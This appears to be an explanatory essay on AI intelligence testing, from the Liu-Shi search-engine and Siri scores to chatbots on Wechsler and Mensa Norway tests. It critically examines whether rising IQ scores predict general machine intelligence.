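# Intelligence tests for AI, from voice assistants to chatbots, and what rising scores predict

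## The argument from rising test scores

Researchers and journalists give intelligence tests to AI systems to compare them with people and with each other. Some use tests that psychologists wrote for humans, and others write their own tests modeled on those. Two results are especially well known. In *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Shi and Liu (2017) reported that Apple's voice assistant Siri scored 23.94 in 2016 on a scale they had written, on which a six-year-old had scored 55.5. In 2023 the Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT most of the verbal half of a standard adult IQ test and arrived at a score of 155, which he described in the Scientific American article *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*.

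The second score came seven years after the first. A line drawn between them on a chart starts well below a first-grader's score and ends above nearly every adult's, and it is very tempting to extend it.

*Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023) does so in three sentences: chatbots get high marks on widely used language tests, so machines are getting smarter by the day, so sooner or later they will acquire "all the remaining aspects of human intelligence". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, put a date on a similar expectation. According to Fortune (2025), he told a German newspaper that he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that do things people cannot do. Neither version spells out the steps in between. With all of them in place, the argument runs like this:

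1. Scores on human-style intelligence tests rose from below a child's to above most adults' in about a decade.
2. The early and the late scores lie on one scale, so the rise is a pace: so many points per year.
3. A high score shows general intelligence in a machine, as it does in a person.
4. General intelligence, measured this way, brings the other verifiable signs of intelligence with it.
5. The pace will hold for a few more years.

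Therefore machines will soon show all the verifiable signs of intelligence, meaning behaviours that count as evidence of intelligence and that an observer can check without knowing what goes on inside the system.

The argument needs all of these steps. If the scores are on different scales, they can't be used to calculate a rate of improvement to project. If a high score means something different in a machine than in a person, even a perfect forecast of next year's score would not show what next year's machine can do. Judging these steps requires knowing what an IQ score is and what kinds of program got the scores.

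### What an IQ score is

An IQ test is made up of shorter tests called subtests. The most common IQ test is the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), the family of tests that Roivainen used. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis of WAIS-IV in a Clinical Sample* lists the ten core subtests of the fourth edition, which include Vocabulary, Arithmetic, Matrix Reasoning, Symbol Search and Digit Span (a test of short-term memory for numbers). In verbal subtests, the tester asks what a word means, or what two things have in common, and scores the answer using a manual. In Roivainen's example, defining a gadget as "like my phone" earns one point, and calling it a small device for a specific task earns two. Other subtests involve shapes and patterns, or speed.

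The points mean nothing until someone knows how other people do. So the makers of the test first give it to a norm sample, a large group chosen to stand for the population; for the American third edition of the WAIS it had 2,450 members. Their results fix what each raw score is worth. On every subtest the tester converts raw points into a scaled score from 1 to 19, on which the norm group averages 10 with a standard deviation of 3, as *Comparing Intellectual and Memory Abilities of Older Autistic Adults* describes for the fourth edition. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely results spread around their average.) The tester then combines the scaled scores and converts the total once more, to a scale with mean 100 and standard deviation 15. The result is a deviation IQ:

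IQ = 100 + 15z, where z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the person's result, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the norm sample. Suppose the norm sample averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and someone scores 64. Then z = (64 − 50) / 10 = 1.4, and the IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.4 = 121. If scores follow a normal, bell-shaped distribution, about 8 percent of people score higher.

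The same formula converts ChatGPT's score of 155 back to z = 55 / 15, or about 3.67. If the bell curve holds that far out, roughly one person in 8,000 scores that high. A norm sample of 2,450 people probably includes nobody at that level, so a score this high depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on results from actual people.

A deviation IQ measures where a person stands relative to a norm sample. Siri's score of 23.94 is an "absolute IQ", which Liu and colleagues computed as a weighted average of marks on a scale from 0 to 100, without using a norm sample.

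Psychologists take results across many tests seriously because of a pattern that Charles Spearman described in 1904. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated, and Spearman concluded that a single general factor, g, accounts for this. That is why a psychologist can give someone an hour or two of puzzles and claim to have learned something about that person's other abilities. Spearman found the pattern in humans, and much of the dispute is about whether it also holds for machines.

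### Benchmarks

IQ tests play a minor role in AI research. Researchers usually compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the examples of GSM-8K, which has over eight thousand elementary-school word problems, and FrontierMath, which has hundreds of problems ranging from undergraduate to research mathematics. A system's score is normally the share of tasks it gets right.

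A benchmark is easy to run but harder to interpret than it looks, because the mix of questions decides what the average means. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of MMLU, a popular benchmark covering many subjects, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a plain average over questions, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry, but nobody has a theory that would make law six times as good an indicator of intelligence. Sühr and colleagues also describe how the language around benchmarks has changed. The makers of early collections called them datasets for checking accuracy on a task. Some later papers describe benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", including benchmarks whose own makers had never claimed that.

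### How voice assistants and chatbots work

Siri and ChatGPT both respond to requests in ordinary language. Underneath they have very little in common.

A voice assistant of the 2010s handled a request in four steps. A speech recogniser turned the sound into text. A classifier then picked the best match for the words from a fixed list of "intents", the things the program could do. Next, the program filled the intent's "slots", the details it needed to act, and finally it ran a scripted action. *Snips Voice Platform* (2018), which describes a toolkit for building such assistants, uses the example of smart lights. If the user asks for light in the kitchen, the classifier picks the intent SwitchLightOn, the program fills the slot "room" with "kitchen", and the lamp goes on.

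Amazon's Alexa worked similarly. *Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017) compares an intent to a function in a computer program and the slots to the function's parameters. Outside developers could add "skills" to Alexa by defining new intents, supplying sample sentences for each, and writing the service that carried out the request. By November 2017 there were more than 25,000 skills. Alexa became more versatile largely because people kept adding to the list of requests it could handle. A March 2023 New York Times article, quoted by MacStories, calls Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant "command-and-control systems" and notes that an assistant tells the user it can't help when a request is not in its code.

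A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network with many adjustable values called weights (about 175 billion in OpenAI's GPT-3). The Yale Review explains how such a model gets its abilities. During training, the network receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program compares these probabilities with the actual next word and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. This repeats many times on web pages, books and transcripts. Developers then train the model further on conversations and instructions, and on the choices of human workers who pick the best of several replies.

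A chatbot has no list of intents and produces some reply to any text. Roivainen illustrates the Similarities subtest with the question of how Harry Potter and Bugs Bunny are alike. An older voice assistant can answer only if a developer foresaw the question or a web search turns something up. A chatbot will always produce an answer, and its training text probably included a great deal about both characters.

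The rise from 23.94 to 155 came from a change of design, so it only loosely measures the growth of one thing. ChatGPT did not develop out of Siri. The Royal Examiner reports that Apple, Amazon and Google have instead been rebuilding their assistants as conversational AI since ChatGPT appeared. A supporter can fairly answer that technologies often advance by switching designs. The projection then assumes either that the current design can still improve a great deal or that another switch will arrive on time, and two data points are not evidence for either assumption.

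### Support and criticism for each premise

The rise in scores is the least disputed part of the argument. TechRadar's *AI took a huge leap in IQ* reports that no AI scored above 90 one year and that OpenAI's o3 model ranked among the brightest humans the next. Voronoi (2025), using data from the website Tracking AI, put o3 at 135. Critics question how much the scores are worth. In the same Voronoi ranking, the vision versions of GPT-4o and Grok-3 scored 63 and 60, far below the text-only leaders. Critics also worry about contamination. If the training data included test questions or close copies of them, a high score may reflect memory rather than reasoning. The Yale Review cites GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones.

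The testers themselves proposed a single scale. *Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (2017), which reports the same marks for Siri and Google, proposes scoring all intelligent systems on it as "equal agents". The press then dropped the qualifications, and Novet, in *Google’s A.I. has nearly twice the IQ of Siri, study says*, reported the 2016 marks as plain IQ scores. The simple objection is that a mark out of 100 and a rank among Americans are different quantities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) raise a more radical objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They point out that intelligence can grow exponentially only if it has a linear ordering, and they doubt that it does. One could combine a system's ratings on every kind of task into one number, but another equally plausible set of weights would give a very different number.

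The inference from a high test score to general intelligence gets its plausibility from Spearman's work. If psychologists may draw that inference about people, refusing to draw it about machines can look like special pleading. Béchard criticises this habit of changing the standard in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Sühr and colleagues reply that the inference was only ever valid for the population on which the test was calibrated. They compare testing a machine this way to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm: the monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. The Yale Review adds that human tests rely on the unstated assumption that the test-taker has not memorised large portions of the internet. These objections don't prove that chatbots lack general intelligence, but they do mean that a high test score is not a sufficient reason to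 believe that they have it.

A machine can do well on a test without showing other signs of intelligence. Supporters expect those signs to accompany a high score because, in people, one skill is often a decent guide to related skills. A critic writing on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog notes that in the 1970s a few lines of code could already beat any human at recalling strings of digits, and this did nothing for self-driving cars or cancer research. Roivainen saw a milder case when the chatbot with the verbal IQ of 155 could not answer the riddle "What is the first name of the father of Sebastian's children?" and said that it lacked the context to know which Sebastian he meant.

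A failure like that is limited evidence. It dates from March 2023, and a newer model may well get the riddle right. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the inference from IQ to broad ability, but they also deny that an obvious error by itself shows a lack of general intelligence. They expect AI to be strange, superhuman at some tasks and subhuman at others, so even a very capable system will sometimes fail at something obvious.

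*Why IQ is a poor test for AI*, by Kowatek, quotes Altman's remark that AI seems to gain "one standard deviation of IQ", or 15 points, every year, along with Altman's caveat that this was "not scientifically accurate". Supporters of the argument can point to several years in which scores climbed quickly. Critics answer that the rise may slow, and Liu and colleagues allowed for that from the start. They thought that machines might either overtake people on their scale or get ever closer to the human level without passing it, and they proposed repeated testing to find out which.

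### Signs of intelligence and intelligence itself

The conclusion is about the behavior machines will show, not whether they will understand anything or be conscious.

People easily slide from claims about intelligence to claims about consciousness. The full headline of the TechRadar article mentions both the leap in IQ and the finding that a quarter of Gen Z thinks AI is conscious, although the article itself says the machines have logic but not consciousness. To avoid this confusion, IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* uses "AGI" for breadth of capability and "strong AI" for a machine with a real mind. Rapaport (2026) draws a similar distinction for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Many people regard passing as a sign of intelligence. Rapaport allows that language models may not be intelligent, but holds that what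 intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take the models to be intelligent.

The argument is easier to defend because it is only about signs of intelligence. The objection that a chatbot merely predicts words, and so cannot really think, does not refute it, since a word predictor could in principle pass every check an observer runs. But the argument is about all the signs, and an IQ test samples only a small part of what people treat as evidence of intelligence, so even a perfect score leaves the rest unchecked.

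## How search engines and voice assistants scored

Siri's score of 23.94 comes from a project that Feng Liu and Yong Shi, two researchers in Beijing, began in 2014 to compare people and machines on the same test every year. They wrote their own scale because, according to *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence* (Liu and Shi, 2015), machines could barely manage the practical tasks in the Wechsler IQ tests.

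### The scale and its weights

Liu and Shi divide intelligence into four abilities: taking in knowledge, mastering it, creating new knowledge and giving knowledge out. Liu and colleagues write a system's IQ as a weighted sum of the four:

Q = a·f(I) + b·f(O) + c·f(S) + d·f(C), where a + b + c + d = 100%

Here f(I) is the mark for taking in knowledge, f(O) for giving it out, f(S) for mastering and storing it, and f(C) for creating it. Twenty psychological experts supplied the weights through the Delphi method, a procedure for pooling expert judgments. *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (Liu and Shi, 2015) lists weights of 10 percent each for taking in and giving out knowledge, 15 percent for mastering it and 65 percent for creating it.

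Fifteen subtests cover the four abilities. Three check whether a tester can give the system the question "1+1=?" by typing it, speaking it and drawing it on paper. Three more check whether the system can answer in text, sound and pictures. The three mastery subtests cover general knowledge ("Which river is the longest in the world?"), translation and arithmetic. The other six come under "knowledge innovation": putting things in order, picking the odd one out, completing an association, telling a story from a few given words, guessing a situation from clues, and finding the rule behind a series. Most people would call some of this reasoning rather than creation, since picking the odd one out of a snake, a tree, a tiger, a dog and a rabbit produces no new knowledge.

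The input and output subtests had one question each, worth 100 marks, and the other nine subtests each had four questions worth 25 marks. A search engine scored zero on a question if the testers couldn't enter it, if the answer took more than three minutes, or if the first search result didn't contain the correct answer.

In 2014 Google got full marks for all three kinds of input, for translation, for arithmetic and for answering in text. It got 75 for general knowledge and zero on the other eight subtests. Multiplying each mark by its weight gives its absolute IQ:

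3 + 3 + 4 + (0.75 × 6) + 3 + 6 + 3 = 26.5

The same calculation, grouped by ability, gives these points for two search engines and the three human age groups:

| Ability | Maximum | Google | Baidu | Age 6 | Age 12 | Age 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in knowledge | 10 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mastering knowledge | 15 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 3 | 6.75 | 12 |
| Creating knowledge | 65 | 0 | 0 | 32.5 | 57.75 | 65 |
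| Giving out knowledge | 10 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Absolute IQ | 100 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 55.5 | 84.5 | 97 |

### What kept the scores down

In the 2014 test, Google scored higher than the eighteen-year-olds on knowledge but lower than the six-year-olds overall. Its overall score was low because all 50 search engines got zero on the same eight subtests, which are worth 72 of the 100 points. Six of these tested creation, and the other two tested answering in sound and in pictures. Google got 26.5 of the remaining 28 points, so it was close to the highest score a search engine could get without a new kind of function.

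Smaller engines did much worse. Nineteen of the 50 scored 6, the score for accepting a typed sum and answering it in text. Only five accepted a spoken question, and only six accepted a picture.

The weights explain only part of the gap between Google and the six-year-olds. If all fifteen subtests counted equally, Google would score 45 and the six-year-olds about 63.

I think the zeros are a bigger problem than the weights, because many of them reflect what search engines were designed to do rather than what machines could do. For example, one question involved sorting eight numbers by size, which any home computer in 2014 could do instantly.

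Google got no marks for the sorting task because its search box had no function for sorting a list. Similarly, a search engine could tell a story about a panda, a rainbow and a hunter only if somebody had already published one and it came up first. The zeros are accurate for these products, but they are weak evidence of how far machines in general were from matching a six-year-old.

### Absolute and relative IQ

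Liu and Shi also give Google a relative IQ of 102.13 on the same test, far higher than its absolute IQ of 26.5. A reader who knows ordinary IQ scores would take the relative score to mean that Google performed like a slightly above-average person.

The relative score compares each test subject with all the others:

relative IQ = 100 + (absolute IQ − average) / S

S is the standard deviation of the absolute scores. The group consisted of 50 search engines and three human age groups, so the average was only about 15.4. Google's score of 102.13 therefore means it did well for a search engine.

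The formula also doesn't multiply by 15, as an ordinary deviation IQ does, so the scores fall in a narrow band, with the eighteen-year-olds at 104.85 and the weakest engines at 99.46. With the multiplication restored, the six-year-olds would have an IQ of about 135 and the eighteen-year-olds about 172, simply because most of their competitors were obscure search engines. The printed figure for Google seems to be a mistake, since the formula gives about 100.65 for its absolute score.

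An earlier and smaller run shows how much depends on the company a system keeps. Liu (2014), in *The Search Engine IQ Test based on the Internet IQ Evaluation Algorithm*, compared seven engines with the same three age groups. The Chinese engine so.com had an absolute IQ of 25 and a relative IQ of 99.48. In the larger run its absolute IQ fell to 23.5, yet its relative IQ rose to 101.69, because dozens of weaker engines had joined the comparison. (The formula gives about 100.5, which is still a rise.)

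Google scored 21 in the smaller run, behind three Chinese engines. Liu attributed this mainly to Google's lack of a tool for recognising images. The test has one question on image input, worth 4 points, and those points would have tied Google for first place.

### How many people took the test

The human scores are also questionable, partly because it is unclear how many people were tested. Liu and Shi write that they tested 150 people, 50 at each age, but the heading over the human marks mentions twenty children, and their other 2015 paper mentions "3 human subject". The marks look like those of individuals. Every one is a multiple of 25, as it would be for one person answering four questions, whereas averages over 50 people would almost never be so round on every subtest. The researchers may have rounded the marks or picked a typical child for each age. Either way, 55.5 is an unreliable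 score for "a six-year-old", and neither paper indicates how much children of that age differ.

Independent review might have caught some of this. Shi's 2017 biography lists him as editor-in-chief of the journal that published a version of the study, *World Search Engine IQ Test Based on the Internet IQ Evaluation Algorithms* (Liu, Shi and Wang, 2015).

### The 2016 scores

Two years later, the machines scored higher. Liu and colleagues report 47.28 for Google, 37.2 for Baidu's assistant Duer, 32.92 for Baidu's search engine and 31.98 for Microsoft's Bing. Siri came last of the seven systems with 23.94, just behind Microsoft's chatbot Xiaobing. The researchers reused the human scores from 2014 in this table instead of testing new people.

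They also published no subtest marks for 2016, so nobody can recalculate Siri's score the way they can Google's from 2014. The 2016 totals don't fit the old rules. Marks in steps of 25 and whole-number weights can only produce totals in steps of a quarter point, which rules out both 47.28 and 23.94. The researchers may have averaged several runs or changed the weights. Google's rise of more than 20 points probably reflects some real improvement, but part of it could come from the change in scoring.

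Under the 2014 weights, a system with no marks for creation can score at most 35. Google and Duer both scored more, so if the weights stayed the same, both must have earned some marks for creation. Yet the same paper puts systems such as Google Brain in a grade that it defines by a creation score of zero.

These grades are separate from the IQ scores. Liu and colleagues put AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, in the third of their grades, alongside phones and home computers. They never gave it the IQ test, so the 47.28 is not its score. Feldman (2017), in *Study Ranks Google as Most Intelligent AI*, took the 47.28 to be the search engine's score and objected to AlphaGo's low grade. Liu and colleagues had argued that the program had no creativity because it learned from human training and followed internal rules. Feldman replied that human players also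 learn from other humans, and that even AlphaGo's makers could not predict its strategies.

*Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* soon changed the scale again, adding subtests for recognising emotions, telling friends from enemies, disguising one's intentions and moving to a given place. It also prints the 2016 machine scores under a heading for 2014, so a reader relying on that paper alone would see no progress.

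### A preschool IQ test for a machine

*Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) reports how another AI system of the period, ConceptNet 4, scored on a real IQ test with a norm sample. The test was the verbal half of the WPPSI-III, the Wechsler test for young children. ConceptNet is a database of everyday facts that volunteers supplied over the web. Each fact links two concepts by one of about twenty relations, as in "a fawn IsA deer".

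ConceptNet could not process the test questions directly, so the researchers wrote just under 500 lines of code to turn each type of question into a set of concepts, look up the best match and return it as an answer. They developed the code on questions they had made up, then ran it on the real test. Ohlsson, a psychologist, scored the answers with the official manual.

On scaled scores, where the average child gets 10, ConceptNet did as follows when compared with children who had just turned four:

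| Subtest | Example of the kind of question | Scaled score |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ...? | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
| Word Reasoning | Name the thing that fits these clues | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

The standard verbal IQ combines the Information, Vocabulary and Word Reasoning subtests. Under the norms for four-year-olds, ConceptNet's scores on these average exactly 10, which gives it a verbal IQ of 100, the average for that age. But a program has no age, so testers have to choose which norms to apply. The same answers earn a verbal IQ of 88 under the norms for five-year-olds and 72 under those for seven-year-olds. The choice of subtests also matters. Scored as a four-year-old, ConceptNet lands at the 79th percentile on its three best subtests and at the 21st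 on its three worst.

Its mistakes were unlike a child's. When given the clues that an animal lives in Africa, has a mane if it is male and is a big yellowish-brown cat, it offered dog, farm, creature, home and cat, in that order. When asked why people put on sunscreen in summer, it answered "UsedFor box". An early version of the code gave "blue" as the colour of nearly everything, including snow.

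Ohlsson and colleagues rightly concluded that the score does not show ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old. A four-year-old with an average vocabulary usually also has a great deal of common sense, and ConceptNet had very little. Instead, they recommended children's IQ tests as a way to compare AI systems and find their weak spots.

### Voice assistants on their home ground

Liu and Shi tested search engines on tasks they weren't built for, and Ohlsson and colleagues did the same with ConceptNet. For its *Annual Digital Assistant IQ Test*, the investment firm Loup Ventures instead asked voice assistants 800 questions of the sort their owners might ask. It checked whether each assistant understood the question and whether it responded correctly. The questions covered local businesses, shopping, navigation, information and commands such as "Remind me to call Steve at 2pm today."

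Despite the name, this is not an IQ test. It has no norm sample, and the result is simply the percentage of correct responses. On smartphones the assistants scored as follows:

| Assistant | April 2017 | July 2018 | August 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | about 75% | 86% | 92.9% |
| Siri | about 66% | 79% | 83% |
| Alexa | not tested | 61% | 79.8% |

The 2017 figures are calculated from the gains Loup Ventures reported a year later, and the 2019 figures come from MacRumors' *Siri Answers 83% of Questions Correctly in Test* (2019). The firm changed some of its questions as the assistants improved, which makes scores from different years harder to compare, as VentureBeat's *Google Assistant wins AI IQ test, Siri beats Alexa and Cortana* points out. Loup Ventures also warns that it may write about companies it invests in.

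Even with those reservations, the results differ sharply from those on the Liu-Shi scale, where Siri scored 23.94 out of 100 in 2016. On this test it scored about 66 percent the following year. Siri can't have improved that much in a year, so the different questions must explain much of the gap. By 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT came out, Google Assistant missed only about 57 of 800 questions. The test was approaching saturation, when the best systems score so close to the maximum that a test no longer separates them, although Siri and Alexa still had room to improve.

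A near-perfect score on this test did not mean the assistants were close to general intelligence. Much of the progress came from people adding functions. In a separate test of smart speakers, Siri on Apple's HomePod gained 22 points in nine months, which Loup Ventures' *Annual Smart Speaker IQ Test* attributes to Apple enabling more kinds of request. Google Assistant owed much of its lead to short answers that Google's search engine extracts from web pages. When the testers asked Alexa what a manicure would cost, it offered to sell them a manicure kit. Loup Ventures doubted that the assistants would ever answer everything, and expected further gains to come from putting more functions under voice control.

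### What Siri runs on in 2026

Apple eventually rebuilt Siri instead of extending its list of functions. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of AI models on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Apple presented the new Siri in June, according to News Anyway's *Siri AI iOS 27 Arrives with Gemini-Powered Upgrade* (2026), and AppleInsider's *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now* (2026) reported its public release in September. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*, calls the new Siri a huge upgrade that arrived later than expected.

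The new Siri can search a user's messages, emails, notes and calendar to answer questions such as when the free cancellation period for a hotel ends. When shown a photo of the New York Knicks' victory parade, it described what was happening and why. The June test version still had trouble with some non-American accents and would not answer questions about the user's activity, even though it had access to the Health app.

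## How chatbots score on human intelligence tests

Testers had to write nearly 500 lines of code to give ConceptNet a preschool IQ test. When Eka Roivainen tested ChatGPT in March 2023, he copied the questions from an adult test into the chat window. Anyone with a test and an account can now do the same. The scores collected this way range from far below the human average to far above it, sometimes for the same model.

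### ChatGPT on the verbal subtests

Roivainen used the third edition of the Wechsler scale, the WAIS-III, which has six verbal and five nonverbal subtests. He writes in Scientific American that ChatGPT took five of the verbal subtests: Vocabulary, Similarities, Information, Comprehension and Arithmetic. Comprehension questions are about everyday situations, such as what to do if your television catches fire. ChatGPT got the maximum score on Similarities and Information, and Roivainen mentions no wrong answers on the other three.

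He left out the sixth verbal subtest, Digit Span, because he thought ChatGPT had nothing like the short-term memory it measures. He also left out all the nonverbal subtests because the chatbot had no eyes, ears or hands.

The score of 155 is therefore an estimate from five of eleven subtests. Roivainen doesn't show the arithmetic, but psychologists usually prorate when a subtest is missing, which here means multiplying the total of the five scaled scores by 6/5. Five perfect scores of 19 add up to 95, and 95 × 6/5 = 114, the same total as six perfect scores. Prorating assumes that the test-taker would have done about as well on the missing subtest as on the rest.

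ChatGPT got full or nearly full marks on all five subtests, so its verbal IQ of 155 is at or near the highest possible on the WAIS-III. A much better chatbot would get about the same score on the same subtests.

The manual also gives more points for more detailed answers, which suits the way chatbots write. ChatGPT's answers were so detailed that Roivainen got irritated and began using the button that stops a response. He had once taken the test himself and writes that he scored below 155 mainly because his answers lacked detail. Among college-educated Americans in the norm sample, the average verbal IQ was 113, and only 5 percent reached 132.

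Roivainen wrote that ChatGPT appears to be very intelligent by any human standard, because people in the norm sample with a high verbal IQ usually have a high overall IQ. But nobody had checked whether verbal and nonverbal scores correlate in chatbots, and in March 2023 ChatGPT couldn't view the nonverbal puzzles. Roivainen also had doubts, because ChatGPT failed the riddle about the father of Sebastian's children. He concluded that IQ tests alone miss some aspects of intelligence.

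### Adding the pictures

By 2024 several chatbots could process images, so researchers could give them more of the test. In *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI*, Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues (2024) gave most of the WAIS-IV, the next edition, to ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Clinical psychologists scored the answers and compared the scores with the norms for people aged 25 to 29.

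The WAIS-IV groups its subtests into four indexes, each scored on the usual IQ scale. The researchers skipped the Processing Speed index because they saw no way to give it to a chatbot and keep the comparison with people valid. A full-scale IQ needs all four indexes, so none of the ten models has one. In the Perceptual Reasoning index, the researchers replaced Block Design, in which people arrange real cubes, with Figure Weights, in which people choose the shapes that balance a pictured scale.

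Six of the models could process images, and they scored as follows:

| Model | Verbal Comprehension | Working Memory | Perceptual Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 141 | 150 | 58 |
| Gemini Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Gemini Goldfish | 141 | 145 | 52 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 138 | 150 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

Fewer than one person in a thousand scores as low as 50. GPT-4o's verbal score is 83 points above its perceptual score, and according to the study, only 0.2 percent of the norm sample had a gap that large. Inferring overall intelligence from verbal IQ, as Roivainen did, is reasonable for most people but would have been badly wrong for nearly every model in this table.

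The working-memory scores deserve less weight than the others. In Digit Span, a psychologist reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it from memory, sometimes backwards. The models received the digits as text, which they could still access while answering. Nine of the ten models got the top score, but most people would too if they could read the digits from a sheet of paper. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledge that access to the text gave the models an advantage.

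Other parts of the procedure put the models at a disadvantage. The researchers kept the psychologist's instruction to listen, and some models replied with remarks such as "Okay, I'm listening!" instead of repeating the digits.

An index score can also hide very uneven subtest scores. Gemini Nano, a model small enough to run on a device instead of in a data centre, had a verbal score of 89, which is a little below average. It got a perfect 19 on the Information subtest, which measures general knowledge, but only 1 on Similarities, which tests the ability to explain how two things are alike.

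The visual scores were already improving in 2024. Claude 3 Opus got a scaled score of 1 on both Matrix Reasoning and Figure Weights, where the human average is 10. Its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 8 and 10. But it still got 1 on Picture Completion, in which people have to say what is missing from a drawing.

USC Viterbi's *Does ChatGPT Belong in Mensa?* (2024) reports that a University of Southern California team found similar weaknesses in the same period. The team showed 24 models puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic test in which people work out the missing figure in a grid. Ahrabian, one of the researchers, said the open-source models "couldn't get anything out of it". Closed-source models such as GPT-4V did somewhat better.

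*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, calls early claims based on chatbots' high scores on verbal tests potentially misleading, because the scores collapsed when researchers modified the tasks.

### Eighteen models on a test from 1996

*Evaluating the Intelligence of large language models* (Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used a broader set of puzzles, giving 18 models an IQ test with 14 verbal, numerical and visual sections. The models included GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, so the study mostly covers the same generation as the WAIS-IV study despite its later date.

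*Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) reports estimated IQs of 89 to 110 for the smallest models, which have about seven billion weights, and 111 to 131 for the largest. GPT-4 answered 79 percent of the verbal questions correctly and 53 percent of the numerical ones. The best models scored about 125 on text and about 103 on pictures.

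Some sections were hard for every model. None gave a single correct answer when asked to count particular shapes inside a larger, overlapping pattern, and none scored above 20 percent on finding the missing number in a sequence.

A visual score of 103 is average for a person, while most models of the same generation scored between 50 and 58 on the visual part of the WAIS-IV. The two tests have different puzzles, which probably explains some of the gap. The test Abdelkarim and colleagues used is also self-scored, and its norms are probably much looser than those of a clinical test. It was first published in 1996, so some of its questions may well have been in the training data.

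The researchers also found that the same model could score differently depending on its hidden instructions. Microsoft's Bing Chat ran one model in creative, precise and balanced modes, each with different instructions. The creative mode reached an estimated IQ of 132, and the balanced mode scored lowest.

The researchers then had one model criticise another's answers before a second attempt. Small models improved with a large model as critic, but large models got worse with a small one, because its bad advice led them to abandon correct answers. A chatbot's IQ score measures the whole setup, including the instructions and any other programs involved.

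### How Tracking AI tests chatbots

Many of the IQ scores in the news come from Tracking AI, a website where Maxim Lott quizzes AI models every day. The site uses the online IQ test from Mensa Norway, a branch of a society for people with high IQs. The test has 35 matrix puzzles, each showing a grid of figures with one missing and several options to fill the gap.

Lott first showed the puzzles to chatbots as images, and all the chatbots failed. But when he read GPT-4's explanations, he noticed that it sometimes reasoned correctly about a picture it had misread. He wanted to know how much of the failure came from misreading the images rather than poor reasoning, so he described all 35 puzzles in words. *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024) explains that he tried to make the descriptions precise enough that a smart blind person could in theory draw each puzzle from them.

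GPT-4 took the worded test twice in March 2024 and averaged 13 correct answers, which gives an IQ of 85. Mensa Norway doesn't give scores below 85, so Lott extended the scale downward himself, at 3 IQ points per question. On the extended scale, random guessing earns 63.5. With six options per puzzle, a guesser gets 35 / 6, or about 5.83, right. That is 7.17 fewer than GPT-4 got:

85 − (3 × 7.17) ≈ 63.5

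Voronoi's *Comparing the IQ of AI Models* (2025) lists a score of 63 for the vision version of GPT-4o, which the model could match by picking letters at random. The score is therefore no evidence that the model solved any of the puzzles, whereas a person with an IQ of 63 can solve some easy ones.

Tracking AI now gives text models the puzzles described in words and vision models the original images. If a model refuses to answer, the program repeats the question, and the site's database lists the number of tries. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test* puts the limit at ten tries, but the prompt it describes, which has the model rate how far it agrees with a statement, sounds more like the site's political quiz. The published score is the average of a model's seven most recent attempts. The site gave no standard deviation with these averages, so readers can't tell whether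 a five-point lead is more than random variation.

OpenAI's o1 model got 25 of the 35 puzzles on the Mensa Norway test right in 2024, but the test is on the public web, and copies of its puzzles may have ended up in training data. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI's Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test*, Lott made a second set of questions and kept it offline to address this problem, and o1 was still well ahead of the other models on the new set.

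These are some of the scores since then, with GPT-4's for comparison:

| Date | Model | Public test | Unpublished test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | GPT-4 | 85 | |
| April 2025 | o3 | 136 | 116 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 145 or 150 | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | | 136 |

The scores from the two columns shouldn't go on one chart. In April 2025, o3 scored 20 points lower on the unpublished test than on the public one. A harder test alone should lower every model's score by about the same amount, but CryptoSlate's figures show GPT-4o losing 31 points, o1 Pro losing 15 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick losing 9. Some models may have benefited more than others from having seen the public puzzles, although without error margins, part of the difference could be noise.

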